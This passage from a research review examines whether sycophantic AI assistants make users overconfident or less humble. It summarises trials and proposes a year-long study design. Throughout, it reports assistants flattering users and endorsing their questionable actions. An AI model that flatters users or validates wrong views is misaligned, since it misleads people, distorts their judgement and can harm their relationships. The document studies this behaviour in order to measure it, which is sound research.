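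Suppose a woman is leaning towards giving $2.50. The assistant praises her generosity but mentions a 10% chance that the money will get lost on the way, which she had overlooked. She settles on $2.20 and feels surer of that amount than she had been of $2.50. Her position is now less extreme, and she is no surer that her first inclination was right. A researcher who measured only her confidence might report a loss of humility, even though she changed her mind for a good reason.

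Researchers also need to compare confidence with accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann's figures of 0.14 standard deviations for confidence and 0.12 for errors do not allow this, because the two scales have different units. If participants instead gave the probability that each answer was correct, the results might look like this:

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
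| No conversation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Default assistant | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| More sycophantic assistant | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

Both assistants increase confidence in this example, but only the sycophantic one makes people more overconfident. The 6-point rise with the default assistant matches what people learned.

Calibration is only part of humility, and none of the experiments had intellectual humility as a main outcome. The closest results are the drop in people admitting fault in their messages and the increase in people rating themselves as better than average. To measure humility about the issue discussed, researchers could add the three-item Specific scale after the conversation, then show all participants a strong new argument against their view. If people who had talked to an agreeable assistant were surer but revised their view as readily as the others, they would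 have lost little humility.

### Do warnings help?

If users become too sure because they mistake a sycophantic assistant for an impartial one, telling them what it does might protect them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with an assistant instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, which took one of three forms:

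- The basic label said only that the chatbot was an AI.
- The sycophancy label added that it might agree with people even when they were wrong.
- The impact label also warned that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect. The other two reduced trust in the assistant and made it seem less objective, but did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People felt just as understood and validated as they did without a label. The researchers cite a similar result for political discussions, in which warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident.

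The labels' effects on perceptions and influence differ less than the title suggests. The two stronger labels lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations and people's ratings of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals for being in the right include reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so the labels may have helped a little.

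They probably didn't help much. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, agreement rather than disapproval raised the same rating by about one point, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from the width of the confidence interval. Even a reduction of 0.2 standard deviations would remove only about a third of that.

The calorie experiment, in which people knew how the advice had been selected, gives some reason to expect this result. But the labels changed perceptions so little that many participants may not have believed the warning applied to them. They may have thought the assistant flattered other people but had judged their own quarrel fairly.

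## What have studies over several weeks found?

A single conversation with an agreeable assistant can make people slightly surer of their views, but this would erode humility over time only if the effect lasted or built up. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to use no AI, and measured their intellectual humility before and after. Those who used the sycophantic assistant ended up as humble as those who used the neutral one. This seems to be the only published trial of how sycophancy affects humility over weeks, so it is important to know how large a loss it could have missed.

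### A three-week trial of sycophantic AI

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults online, in proportions that matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity, and reported results for 1,364 of them. All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, and had the same instructions on tone and style. One extra instruction made the model sycophantic. Making it neutral took two steps, because language models tend to agree with users by default. The model first wrote a reply without any instruction about taking sides, and a second pass removed any validating language. For the challenging version, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user seemed to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

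People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations, four a week, of 7 to 20 turns each. For each conversation, they chose one of 16 topics about their personal lives. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that an assistant's approval could do some harm. Each conversation started with no chat history. The group without AI completed only the first and last questionnaires.

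Dropout was low for a study of this length. In the AI groups, 84.3% of participants completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the three assistants. In the group without AI, 90% completed both questionnaires.

The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. A positive d means that the sycophantic group scored higher.

| Outcome | Difference (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
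| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.719 |

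The two groups' humility was practically identical. The sycophantic assistant also did not significantly inflate people's opinions of themselves, although Rathje and colleagues had found that a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average. Participants in Rathje's study talked to the chatbots about politics rather than personal dilemmas, which may partly explain the difference.

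Participants also reported after every session how certain they felt of their perspective. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It was higher with the sycophantic assistant than with the challenging one, but not significantly higher than with the neutral one. The difference may therefore come from the challenging assistant lowering certainty rather than the sycophantic one raising it.

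The flat trend is weaker evidence against a build-up of certainty than it looks, because participants could discuss a different topic each time. If someone discussed a friendship on Monday, her sleep on Wednesday and her job on Friday, her Friday rating would show how sure she was about her job, not whether she had grown surer about the friendship. The ratings suggest that later conversations did not make people more certain than earlier ones had, but they do not show what happens when someone returns to the same dispute twelve times.

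### How large a loss could the trial have missed?

The main text of the article gives no confidence interval for the humility result, but the number of participants allows a rough estimate. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 341 people:

standard error of d ≈ √(1/341 + 1/341) ≈ 0.077

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.077, or −0.14 to 0.16

The actual interval is probably narrower, because the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. If starting and final scores correlated at 0.7, as scores on the Comprehensive scale did over three months, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.12.

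A loss of more than about 0.14 standard deviations in three weeks is therefore unlikely, at least on this questionnaire. For comparison, the twelve-minute dialogue that Mahjabin and Baten tested raised scores on the General scale by about 0.25 standard deviations relative to an unrelated chat. Ibrahim and colleagues would very probably have detected a drop of that size after three weeks of sycophancy, since they detected differences of 0.19 and 0.20 in other outcomes. They could easily have missed a loss of 0.05 or 0.10, which would matter if it kept growing for a year.

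The article's main text also reports the humility result only for the sycophantic and neutral assistants, so it does not show whether using AI at all had an effect. If average humility on a seven-point scale fell from 5.5 to 5.3 in both groups but stayed at 5.5 among people without AI, the difference between the assistants would be zero even though using either one had eroded humility.

A comparison with the group without AI would be hard to interpret in any case. People in the AI groups spent twelve sessions thinking about questionable decisions, which might make anyone humbler, while the others had no task. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) partly addressed this problem by assigning 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing text-based word games. The games gave the comparison group a similar daily routine but didn't make them reflect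 on their lives.

### Reasons a real effect might not show

Sycophancy may have made participants humbler by making them feel understood, but surer of themselves by agreeing with them, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Research on close relationships suggests that feeling understood makes people less defensive. From the start, participants felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks even though the assistant kept no record of earlier conversations.

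Ibrahim and colleagues instead interpret the absence of a gain in humility as a benefit that the sycophantic assistant failed to provide. They had reason to expect a gain, because people tend to become humbler when other people make them feel understood. A simpler explanation is that feeling understood by a chatbot has little effect on humility. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because no group had an assistant that was equally understanding but did not agree with users.

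The measure of humility is another source of doubt. The article does not name the questionnaire in its main text, and on some scales a gain in respect for other people's views can hide a loss of doubt about one's own. Self-ratings can also miss a loss that people don't notice in themselves. The trial did not test whether people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, or how they responded to a good counterargument.

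Personal dilemmas are also an unusual test of overconfidence, since nobody can easily tell whether a participant was right to end a friendship. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant about tax law or vaccines might become too sure of claims that are plainly false. Political opinions could also respond differently, because people usually hold them for years and may hear the same view endorsed repeatedly.

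The trial was a severe test in some ways, because the researchers chose topics on which approval was most likely to be unwarranted and told the assistant to approve. But GPT-4o was more than a year old when the trial began in 2026, and many assistants now remember past conversations, so in other ways the trial was milder than ordinary use. An assistant with memory could treat a user's account of a quarrel as fact and base advice on it a month later. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite recent evidence that personalisation may make models more sycophantic.

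### A slower route through other people

The trial's clearest effects were on participants' relationships. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also preferred friends and family over the AI as a source of advice by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did, a difference that appeared early and persisted.

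These findings bear on humility because friends and relatives are often the ones who tell people they are wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant and then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). A woman who feels this way about a quarrel with her sister may never mention it to a friend who would have taken the sister's side.

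Over months, losing such conversations could make people less aware of their mistakes, even if no single reply from the assistant did so. A three-week study would probably be too short to show this, because people learn most of what they know about their own fallibility from years of being corrected.

This is still a hypothesis. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and an inclination to ask an AI for advice does not show that people ask their friends less often. The researchers had also preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They ran a further study with 1,099 people to check whether sycophancy had worsened people's views of the friends and relatives they discussed. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective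 less, than people who used the neutral one.

This last result also helps explain the null result for humility. Cheng and colleagues found large effects on how people judged their own behaviour in a conflict, but they compared an agreeable assistant with a disapproving one. The effects of agreement seem to be much smaller when the comparison is a neutral assistant.

### Heavy use and assigned use

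Outside a trial, people choose which assistant to use and how much to use it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their assistants without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, whereas those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So some of the people who hear a lot of agreement from an AI wanted it, and they may have differed from others before they ever used one.

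*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. It studied outcomes such as loneliness and time spent with real people. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 a day each. The assigned version and kind of conversation made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

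These results don't show whether heavy use caused harm. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often because they are lonely, and a bad month at work could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The lack of an effect of assignment doesn't rule out harm from heavy use, because the researchers assigned kinds of chatbot and conversation, not hours of use.

A study of humility would face the same difficulty. Suppose that after six months, heavy users of an assistant average 5.0 on a humility scale and light users average 5.4. If the heavy users had also averaged 5.0 at the start, perhaps because confident people enjoy being told they are right, the assistant would have changed nothing. Even if only the heavy users' scores fell, the cause would be unclear, because something else in their lives might have made them both more confident and more eager to talk to a chatbot.

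### A year of loneliness data and two scales

No trial has yet followed chatbot users' humility for a year, but Folk and Dunn followed loneliness for that long in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, asking how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions. They tested whether changes in chatbot use predicted later changes in loneliness, and the reverse.

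The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, increased chatbot use predicted increased isolation four months later, and isolation predicted more chatbot use. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

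The broader measure, which was also more stable, may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small change. Or chatbots may affect emotional isolation but not other aspects of social connection. The result from the single question may also be due to chance, since one answer is noisier than an average of several. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

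Humility researchers could run into the same problem if they used both the General scale, on which scores are very stable, and questions about a recent argument, to which answers change more readily. If only one measure showed a loss, researchers could emphasise whichever result they preferred, unless they had said beforehand which measure would be decisive.

The loneliness study also shows how hard it is to keep participants for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey, but only 979 completed all four. At any one time, 26% to 30% of participants reported using chatbots socially, so even a large sample contained a modest number of the people the researchers most wanted to study.

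### Tracking calibration

Some researchers have compared people's confidence with their performance instead of asking about humility. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem, and could use ChatGPT. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were correct, but participants' confidence in their answers was 34.6 percentage points higher.

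The 35-point gap between confidence and correctness may overstate participants' overconfidence, because the two figures probably describe different groups. The survey asked only those who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought the solution was correct. The percentages fit 14 confident people out of 17 ChatGPT users, and 11 correct answers out of all 23 participants. If all 11 correct answers came from ChatGPT users, 65% of those users would have been right and 82% confident, a gap of about 18 points.

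The study also can't show that six months of AI use changed anyone's calibration. It had no comparison group, and only 21 to 36 people took part in each survey. Some of them joined late or left early, so average accuracy could have fallen between surveys because different people answered. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot and say that causal claims would need a randomised trial. Participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so the results also don't show how well calibrated they would have been without it.

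A much larger experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), randomly assigned people to five groups, one of which had no AI, but tested calibration only once rather than over months. People predicted their own scores on a six-question final test. On average, they underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences across all five groups were not significant (p = 0.219).

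That test was not very sensitive to an effect of ordinary AI use, because it looked for any difference among five groups at once. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the gap of 0.40 questions between the group without AI and the group with the ordinary assistant is about twice its standard error. That is weak evidence of a difference, especially as it is one of ten possible pairwise comparisons. If the difference is real, the people with AI rated themselves higher relative to their actual scores, but this made their self-ratings more accurate, because everyone had started out underestimating themselves.

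The experiment also measured how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. It averaged 75% in the group without AI and 70% in the group with the ordinary assistant, and again the five groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.662). This analysis left out more than 40% of participants because the figure can't be calculated for someone who got every answer right or every answer wrong.

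Neither study shows whether calibration gets better or worse over months of use. It could improve as people learn where an assistant fails, or get worse if they stop checking its answers or if the assistant improves faster than they revise their opinion of it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. Its questions for future research include how calibration changes as people spend more time with AI and as the systems change.

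## How should a study follow humility over months?

No published study has followed people's humility through a year of AI use. A good one would compare people who use an ordinary assistant, people who use a less agreeable one, and people who use AI less. It would test all three groups without AI. The twelve-month design proposed below combines instruments and methods researchers have already used.

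### The three groups

Participants would be adults who already use AI every week. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that experiments introducing people to AI are getting harder to run because non-users are becoming scarce. They instead took AI away from 625 ChatGPT users for either one day or 14 days.

All participants would switch to a free assistant supplied by the researchers. Like many commercial assistants, it would remember past conversations. The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups.

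| Group | Assistant | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A current model as shipped | As much as they like |
| Neutral | The same model, stripped of agreement and disagreement | As much as they like |
| Less AI | A current model as shipped | Regular encouragement to use AI less |

Comparing the default and neutral groups would show the effect of an ordinary assistant's agreement. Comparing the default and less-AI groups would show the effect of the amount of use, including anything people learn from the assistant. The second comparison is necessary because both assistants might erode humility equally.

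A group that gave up AI for the whole year would provide a sharper contrast, but few people would join it. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to stop for $40 a week, which would cost $2,080 per person over a year. Even in their two-week group, 19% of those who finished the study had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

An assistant that challenges users is better left for a later trial, because it would test a possible remedy and adding a group for it would leave fewer people in the others. A crossover trial, one of the designs listed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), would need fewer participants because everyone would use both assistants in random order. But if the first assistant caused a lasting loss of humility, that loss would carry over into the months with the second.

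### Fixed assignment and encouragement

The researchers control whether each person gets the default or the neutral version, but over a year, users' requests may make the neutral version less neutral. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this risk before a month-long trial of AI that behaves like a friend. They simulated users who asked the AI to change its style partway through a conversation. These requests shifted the style by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale when a written instruction had set it, but by less than 0.25 points when the team had set it by altering the model's internal activity directly.

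That method requires researchers to have access to the model's internal workings. A simpler option is the second pass that Ibrahim and colleagues used to remove validating language from each reply. It may also be harder to override, since it happens after the model has written the reply.

Researchers cannot control how often adults use AI for a year, so they would encourage the less-AI group to cut back. On three randomly chosen days a week, a text message would ask them to go without AI that day. Many would sometimes ignore it. The safest analysis still compares everyone in the two groups, whether or not they followed the requests, but this understates the effect of using less AI. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only 17.1% of patients offered a medical chatbot used it, and the estimated effects on those users were about five times as large as the differences between the groups.

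To estimate the effect of use itself, researchers can divide one difference by another:

effect per weekly hour = difference in humility ÷ difference in weekly hours

Suppose the default group uses AI for 5 hours a week and ends with an average humility score of 5.40, while the less-AI group uses it for 3 hours and ends at 5.46. The estimate is (5.40 − 5.46) ÷ (5 − 3), or −0.03 points for each weekly hour of AI use.

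*Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind this method. Here, the messages must reduce AI use, must affect humility only by reducing it, and must not lead anyone to use AI more. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because a request to manage without AI might make people reflect on how much they rely on it. The wording should therefore be plain, and the default group should get equally frequent messages about something unrelated, such as backing up their files. The calculation also assumes that every hour of AI use has the same effect, which may be wrong.

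Encouraging people on random days would also let researchers compare each person's encouraged days with their other days. *Experience sampling method studies in physical activity research* describes this "within-person encouragement design". *Causal effects of sedentary breaks on affective and cognitive parameters* used it to test three-minute breaks from sitting and found it feasible. The design suits quick effects, such as how people feel just after a break. Slow erosion would affect encouraged and other days alike, so only the comparison between groups could reveal it.

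### Topics people discuss and topics they don't

If a year with an assistant makes someone surer about nuclear power, the change may be limited to that topic or part of a general loss of humility. To find out, researchers need to track how sure each person is about topics they discuss with the AI and about similar topics they don't.

At the start, participants would rate their views on a list of public issues. The researchers would then pick three pairs of issues for each person, matched for how certain the person is, how much they know and how much they care. A coin toss would decide which issue in each pair the person discusses, because people choosing for themselves might pick the issues on which they were already becoming surer.

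Each week, the researchers would message each participant and invite them to spend ten minutes on one of the three chosen topics. The default and neutral groups would discuss it with their assistant, and the less-AI group would read or make notes about it without AI, so that all three groups think about it. Over 50 weeks, each topic would come up 16 or 17 times. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, by contrast, people could change topic at every session.

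*How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) provides a precedent. The researchers randomly chose two of ten case discussions for each of 759 business students to prepare with an AI, and blocked access for the other eight. In the sessions they observed, 92% to 99% of the assigned students started a conversation, but only 38% to 67% continued it for ten minutes. Many of the weekly conversations in a year-long study would probably be short too.

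The table shows how the results might look for how sure people are that their view is correct, on a nine-point scale.

| Group | Change on discussed topics | Change on undiscussed topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.7 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Discussing a topic with the neutral assistant raises certainty by 0.3 points, and agreement cannot cause that increase. The default assistant's agreement adds 0.2 points on discussed topics only (0.5 − 0.3) and another 0.2 on all topics (0.2 − 0.0). Researchers who looked only at the gap between each person's discussed and undiscussed topics would miss the general effect, because it raises certainty on both equally.

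The undiscussed topics must stay out of participants' conversations with AI. Researchers cannot enforce this in everyday life, but they can check the chat logs and repeat the analysis without any topics that came up anyway. They should not apply the coin toss to private matters, because it would be wrong to tell someone not to ask about an illness or a divorce. The weekly questions about disagreements would cover private matters instead.

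### A schedule for the year

| When | Measures |
|---|---|
| Before the start | All the measures below, as a baseline |
| Every week | Questions about one recent difference of opinion |
| Every three months | General humility; certainty and topic-specific humility on all six topics; mood |
| Week 26 and week 50 | Calibration and "I don't know" tasks without AI; a test of deference to AI |
| Week 50 | Ratings by the same two or three informants as at the start |
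| Weeks 51 and 52 | No AI for anyone, then all the self-ratings and unaided tasks again |

Participants would answer the six questions from Rudnev and colleagues each week. The questions take little time, and a year of answers would average out the large differences between one argument and the next. They use the phrase "difference in opinion" because some people the researchers interviewed were uncomfortable discussing "disagreements". Participants would also report whom they disagreed with, including whether it was the AI, or that they had no disagreements that week.

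Answering such questions for a year might itself make people humbler, since keeping a diary about social events has improved people's reasoning about conflicts. A random quarter of each group should therefore get the questions only once a month. If that quarter's humility changes differently from everyone else's, the questions are having an effect.

**Quarterly scales.** The General scale is a reasonable choice because scores on it rose in Mahjabin and Baten's experiment, which shows that they can change. Researchers should add the items on respect for others and discomfort with one's limitations, and report the three parts separately. They should also use separate certainty questions for clarity and correctness.

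The unaided tasks would include factual questions about the discussed topics, the undiscussed topics and unrelated subjects. As in *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants would rate their confidence after each answer. Each test needs new questions of equal difficulty, and researchers should randomize the order in which each participant gets the question sets, so that an unexpectedly easy set doesn't make everyone look better on the same date.

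A refusal to answer may be hard to interpret. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports that people who had just lost access to an AI gave up more often than people who had never used it. Someone who clicks "I don't know" may therefore have recognised a gap in her knowledge, or she may not want to make the effort. Providing separate buttons for "I don't know" and "skip", and recording how long people spend on each question, would help distinguish the two.

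A test of deference would have participants answer some questions, see a recorded AI answer to each, and decide whether to change their own. Some of the AI's answers would be wrong. The test would show whether people keep a well-founded answer when an AI contradicts it, which no humility questionnaire measures.

**The period without AI.** The last two weeks would show whether any change persists after people stop using AI. A user might be overconfident in week 50 because an assistant had praised her that morning, and be back to normal two weeks later. But stopping can also affect people in other ways. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly more (by 0.10 standard deviations) among people asked to stop for two weeks than among those who stopped for a day, and some turned to friends or colleagues with questions they would have asked an AI. Such conversations might restore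 some humility, so the main comparison should use the results from week 50, before the break.

### Measuring what people are exposed to

Two people in the default group could have very different years. With their consent, the assistant's logs would record:

- hours of conversation
- the share of replies that agree with a view the user has expressed
- how often the assistant raises a counterargument without being asked
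- which version of the model wrote each reply

Logs measure time spent more reliably than self-reports. When *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' estimates with their records, about 40% of the estimates were off by more than 25%, and almost all of those were too high. Hours also allow a fairer comparison than message counts if some people type and others talk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used duration for this reason.

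But hours of use don't measure how much unwarranted agreement someone receives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that the company's assistant was sycophantic in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Suppose two people each use an assistant for five hours a week. One mostly writes code and asks for personal advice twice a month, while the other has 40 conversations a month about her relationship. At these rates, the first would get sycophantic advice about once every six months, and the second about ten times a month.

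The model version also matters. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in difficult conversations about relationships. A user who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in June could receive much less unwarranted agreement for the rest of the year without changing their habits.

Counting agreement is not enough either, because a reply can both agree with the user and challenge them, as in "good plan, but have you checked the notice period?" In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default assistant mostly supported the user's leaning but still moved people away from it, probably because it also raised counterarguments. Researchers should therefore score agreement and challenge separately. A language model can do most of the scoring if researchers check a sample by hand, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

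The logs also reflect the user's behaviour. Someone who is usually right will get more agreement, and someone who is stubborn may too. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. If people who received more agreement became less humble, their stubbornness might explain both the agreement and the loss of humility. Researchers can use the logs to check whether the default and neutral groups had different experiences, but they need the random assignment to establish that the difference affected humility.

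Researchers can measure the assistant's tendency to agree with users by sending it the same messages every month. Conlon and Schwardmann used 60 opening messages, one from each side of 30 decisions. An assistant that supports both sides is agreeing with whoever is asking. This measure doesn't depend on what participants write, and it would reveal a change in the model even if the provider hadn't announced one.

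Participants should also rate the assistant on the uncritical agreement items of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, because the neutral version may also seem to take their side.

Even a large trial would reveal little about rare, extreme conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated analysis on 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, if 1,000 people each had 300 conversations in a year, about 230 of those conversations would have this potential. They could matter greatly to the people involved without changing the group's average much.

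### What different results would mean

All the patterns in this table are differences from a comparison group, either the neutral group or the less-AI group.

| Result in the default group | Most likely conclusion | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty rises only on discussed topics | A local effect | Whether people learned enough about those topics to justify it |
| Unaided calibration gets worse, on undiscussed topics too | General erosion | Whether people are overconfident or have only become less accurate |
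| Humility scores rise, and people defer more to wrong AI answers | Dependence | Whether they also give up correct answers when the AI disagrees |
| Certainty rises and calibration improves | Learning | Whether people still respond to good counterarguments |
| Certainty rises, then falls back in the two weeks without AI | A temporary effect of current use | Whether people who hardly used AI show the same fall |

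A claim of general erosion requires the strongest evidence. Worse calibration on topics people had not discussed with the AI would be more convincing if the weekly questions or informants' reports also showed a loss of humility. A fall in General scale scores alone could mean that people had only changed how they describe themselves.

An assistant might teach someone a good deal about rent control, flatter her views on nuclear power and make her more dependent on AI for everything else, all at the same time. With so many measures, researchers could find some support for almost any conclusion. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends specifying what would count as an adverse change, and why. For this design, the best main outcome is probably the difference between the default and neutral groups in overconfidence on undiscussed topics in week 50, because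 measuring overconfidence doesn't depend on people knowing how humble they are.

### Who takes part and who stays

Random assignment avoids the self-selection that distorts surveys comparing heavy and light users, but the people who agree to participate may still be unusual. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the companion service Character.AI were more likely to donate their chat histories if they had used it for longer, and less likely if they used it more intensively or had higher well-being. A trial that requires access to chat logs might therefore miss some of the heaviest users.

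Dropout is more dangerous, because it can create a difference between groups that started out alike. Suppose the neutral assistant has no effect, but a fifth of its users find it irritating and leave. If those people average 5.0 on a humility scale and the rest average 5.5, the group's average appears to rise from 5.4 to 5.5. Researchers might conclude that the default assistant had eroded humility, when the difference arose only because its users stayed and some of the neutral assistant's users left.

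Zhao and colleagues lost 14% of the people they asked to stop using AI for two weeks and 26% of those they asked to stop for a day. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the other group only $5.71, which may explain the gap. A study should therefore pay all groups equally, and pay them for answering questions, not for using the assistant. Kirk and colleagues let people miss one session a week, and 91% of those who began the conversations reached the end of the month. People who stop using the assistant should still get the questionnaires, or at least a short version.

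Participants might also secretly use AI in the unaided tasks. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8% of survey respondents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk admitted using AI to answer, while nobody recruited through Prolific did. The default group may be more tempted to cheat than the less-AI group, which would bias the comparison. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and detected ChatGPT use on people's other devices. Testing some participants in person would show how much cheating the software misses.

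### When the model changes during the study

A new model can change both what an assistant tells people and how they use it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges from the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The share of conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the model rose from about 11% to almost 50%, increasing markedly after the release of GPT-4o.

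In a year-long study, it seems wiser to allow model updates and give them to every group on the same day. If researchers kept the same model throughout, as Kirk and colleagues did for a month, it would be out of date by the end of the year, and participants might go back to better assistants. Updating every group together would avoid favouring one, although the result would be an average over several models. Researchers could use the monthly test messages to check whether the default and neutral versions still differed.

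### Privacy

Chat histories can reveal illnesses, debts and affairs, and they describe friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Most people may still be willing to share them on certain terms. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 91.7% of 205 Swiss residents agreed to donate chatbot data from the experiment. Those who could set conditions limited what the data was for, where researchers stored it and how long they kept it.

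People may be less willing to share their full chat history, or to share data when researchers ask more than once. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that researchers went back to 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories and received data from 55.4% of them.

The safest approach is to score conversations on the participant's own device and send the researchers only the results, such as "14 replies agreed, 3 raised counterarguments". Researchers would still need some full conversations to check the scoring, but participants could first remove anything sensitive, as they could in *The Rise of AI Companions*.

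Participants should also be able to change their minds about sharing their data. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), they could not have their histories deleted later, because the researchers kept no record of which history belonged to whom. That protects anonymity, but a year-long study must link each person's logs to their questionnaires. While the link exists, researchers can delete a person's data on request, and they should destroy the link once the analysis is finished.

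People may write differently when they know that researchers will see their conversations. Karnam and colleagues avoided this by collecting chat histories that people had already written. A trial could also ask volunteers for their earlier chat histories and check whether their topics changed after they joined.

### Is it ethical to assign people to flattery?

Giving participants an assistant instructed to flatter would produce the largest contrast. Many people would choose such an assistant anyway, but choosing one is different from having a researcher assign it in secret. Over a year, it could lead participants to lose friendships or make bad decisions about money or health, which a debriefing cannot undo.

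The proposed design avoids this by reducing agreement instead of increasing it. People in the default group get the kind of assistant they were already using, so the study adds little risk for them. However, this design makes the difference between the groups smaller, so an effect is harder to detect. The neutral assistant also carries some risk, since a distressed user may need reassurance. It should therefore remain warm and still agree that someone in danger needs help.

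Researchers cannot tell participants exactly how the versions differ, because participants might then discount what the assistant tells them. But researchers can tell them before they join that the study compares styles of assistant, that some styles may affect their judgement, and that they can leave at any time and keep what they have earned. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end a conversation, weekly educational material, and a full explanation at the end.

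A year-long trial also needs an independent board that can see the results before the researchers do. The board should decide in advance what would make it stop the trial, such as a clear rise in severe distress in one group. It shouldn't stop the trial over a small fall in humility at three months, because that may be chance, and the purpose of the study is to find out whether such a fall lasts. Participants should know these rules when they agree to take part.

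## How can real change be told from measurement error?

People who fill in the same humility questionnaire twice rarely get the same score, even if they haven't changed. Someone may hesitate between "agree" and "slightly agree" and choose differently the second time. A group's average is steadier, but it can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A year-long study needs ways to rule those reasons out and enough participants to detect what may be a small loss.

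### One person's score

The reliable-change index shows whether one person's score has changed by more than measurement error would readily explain. Mahjabin and Baten calculated it for the General scale, with each statement rated from 1 to 7. The calculation uses the standard deviation of people's first scores (0.763) and the scale's reliability (an alpha of 0.864):

standard error of one score = 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) ≈ 0.281

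standard error of a change = 0.281 × √2 ≈ 0.398

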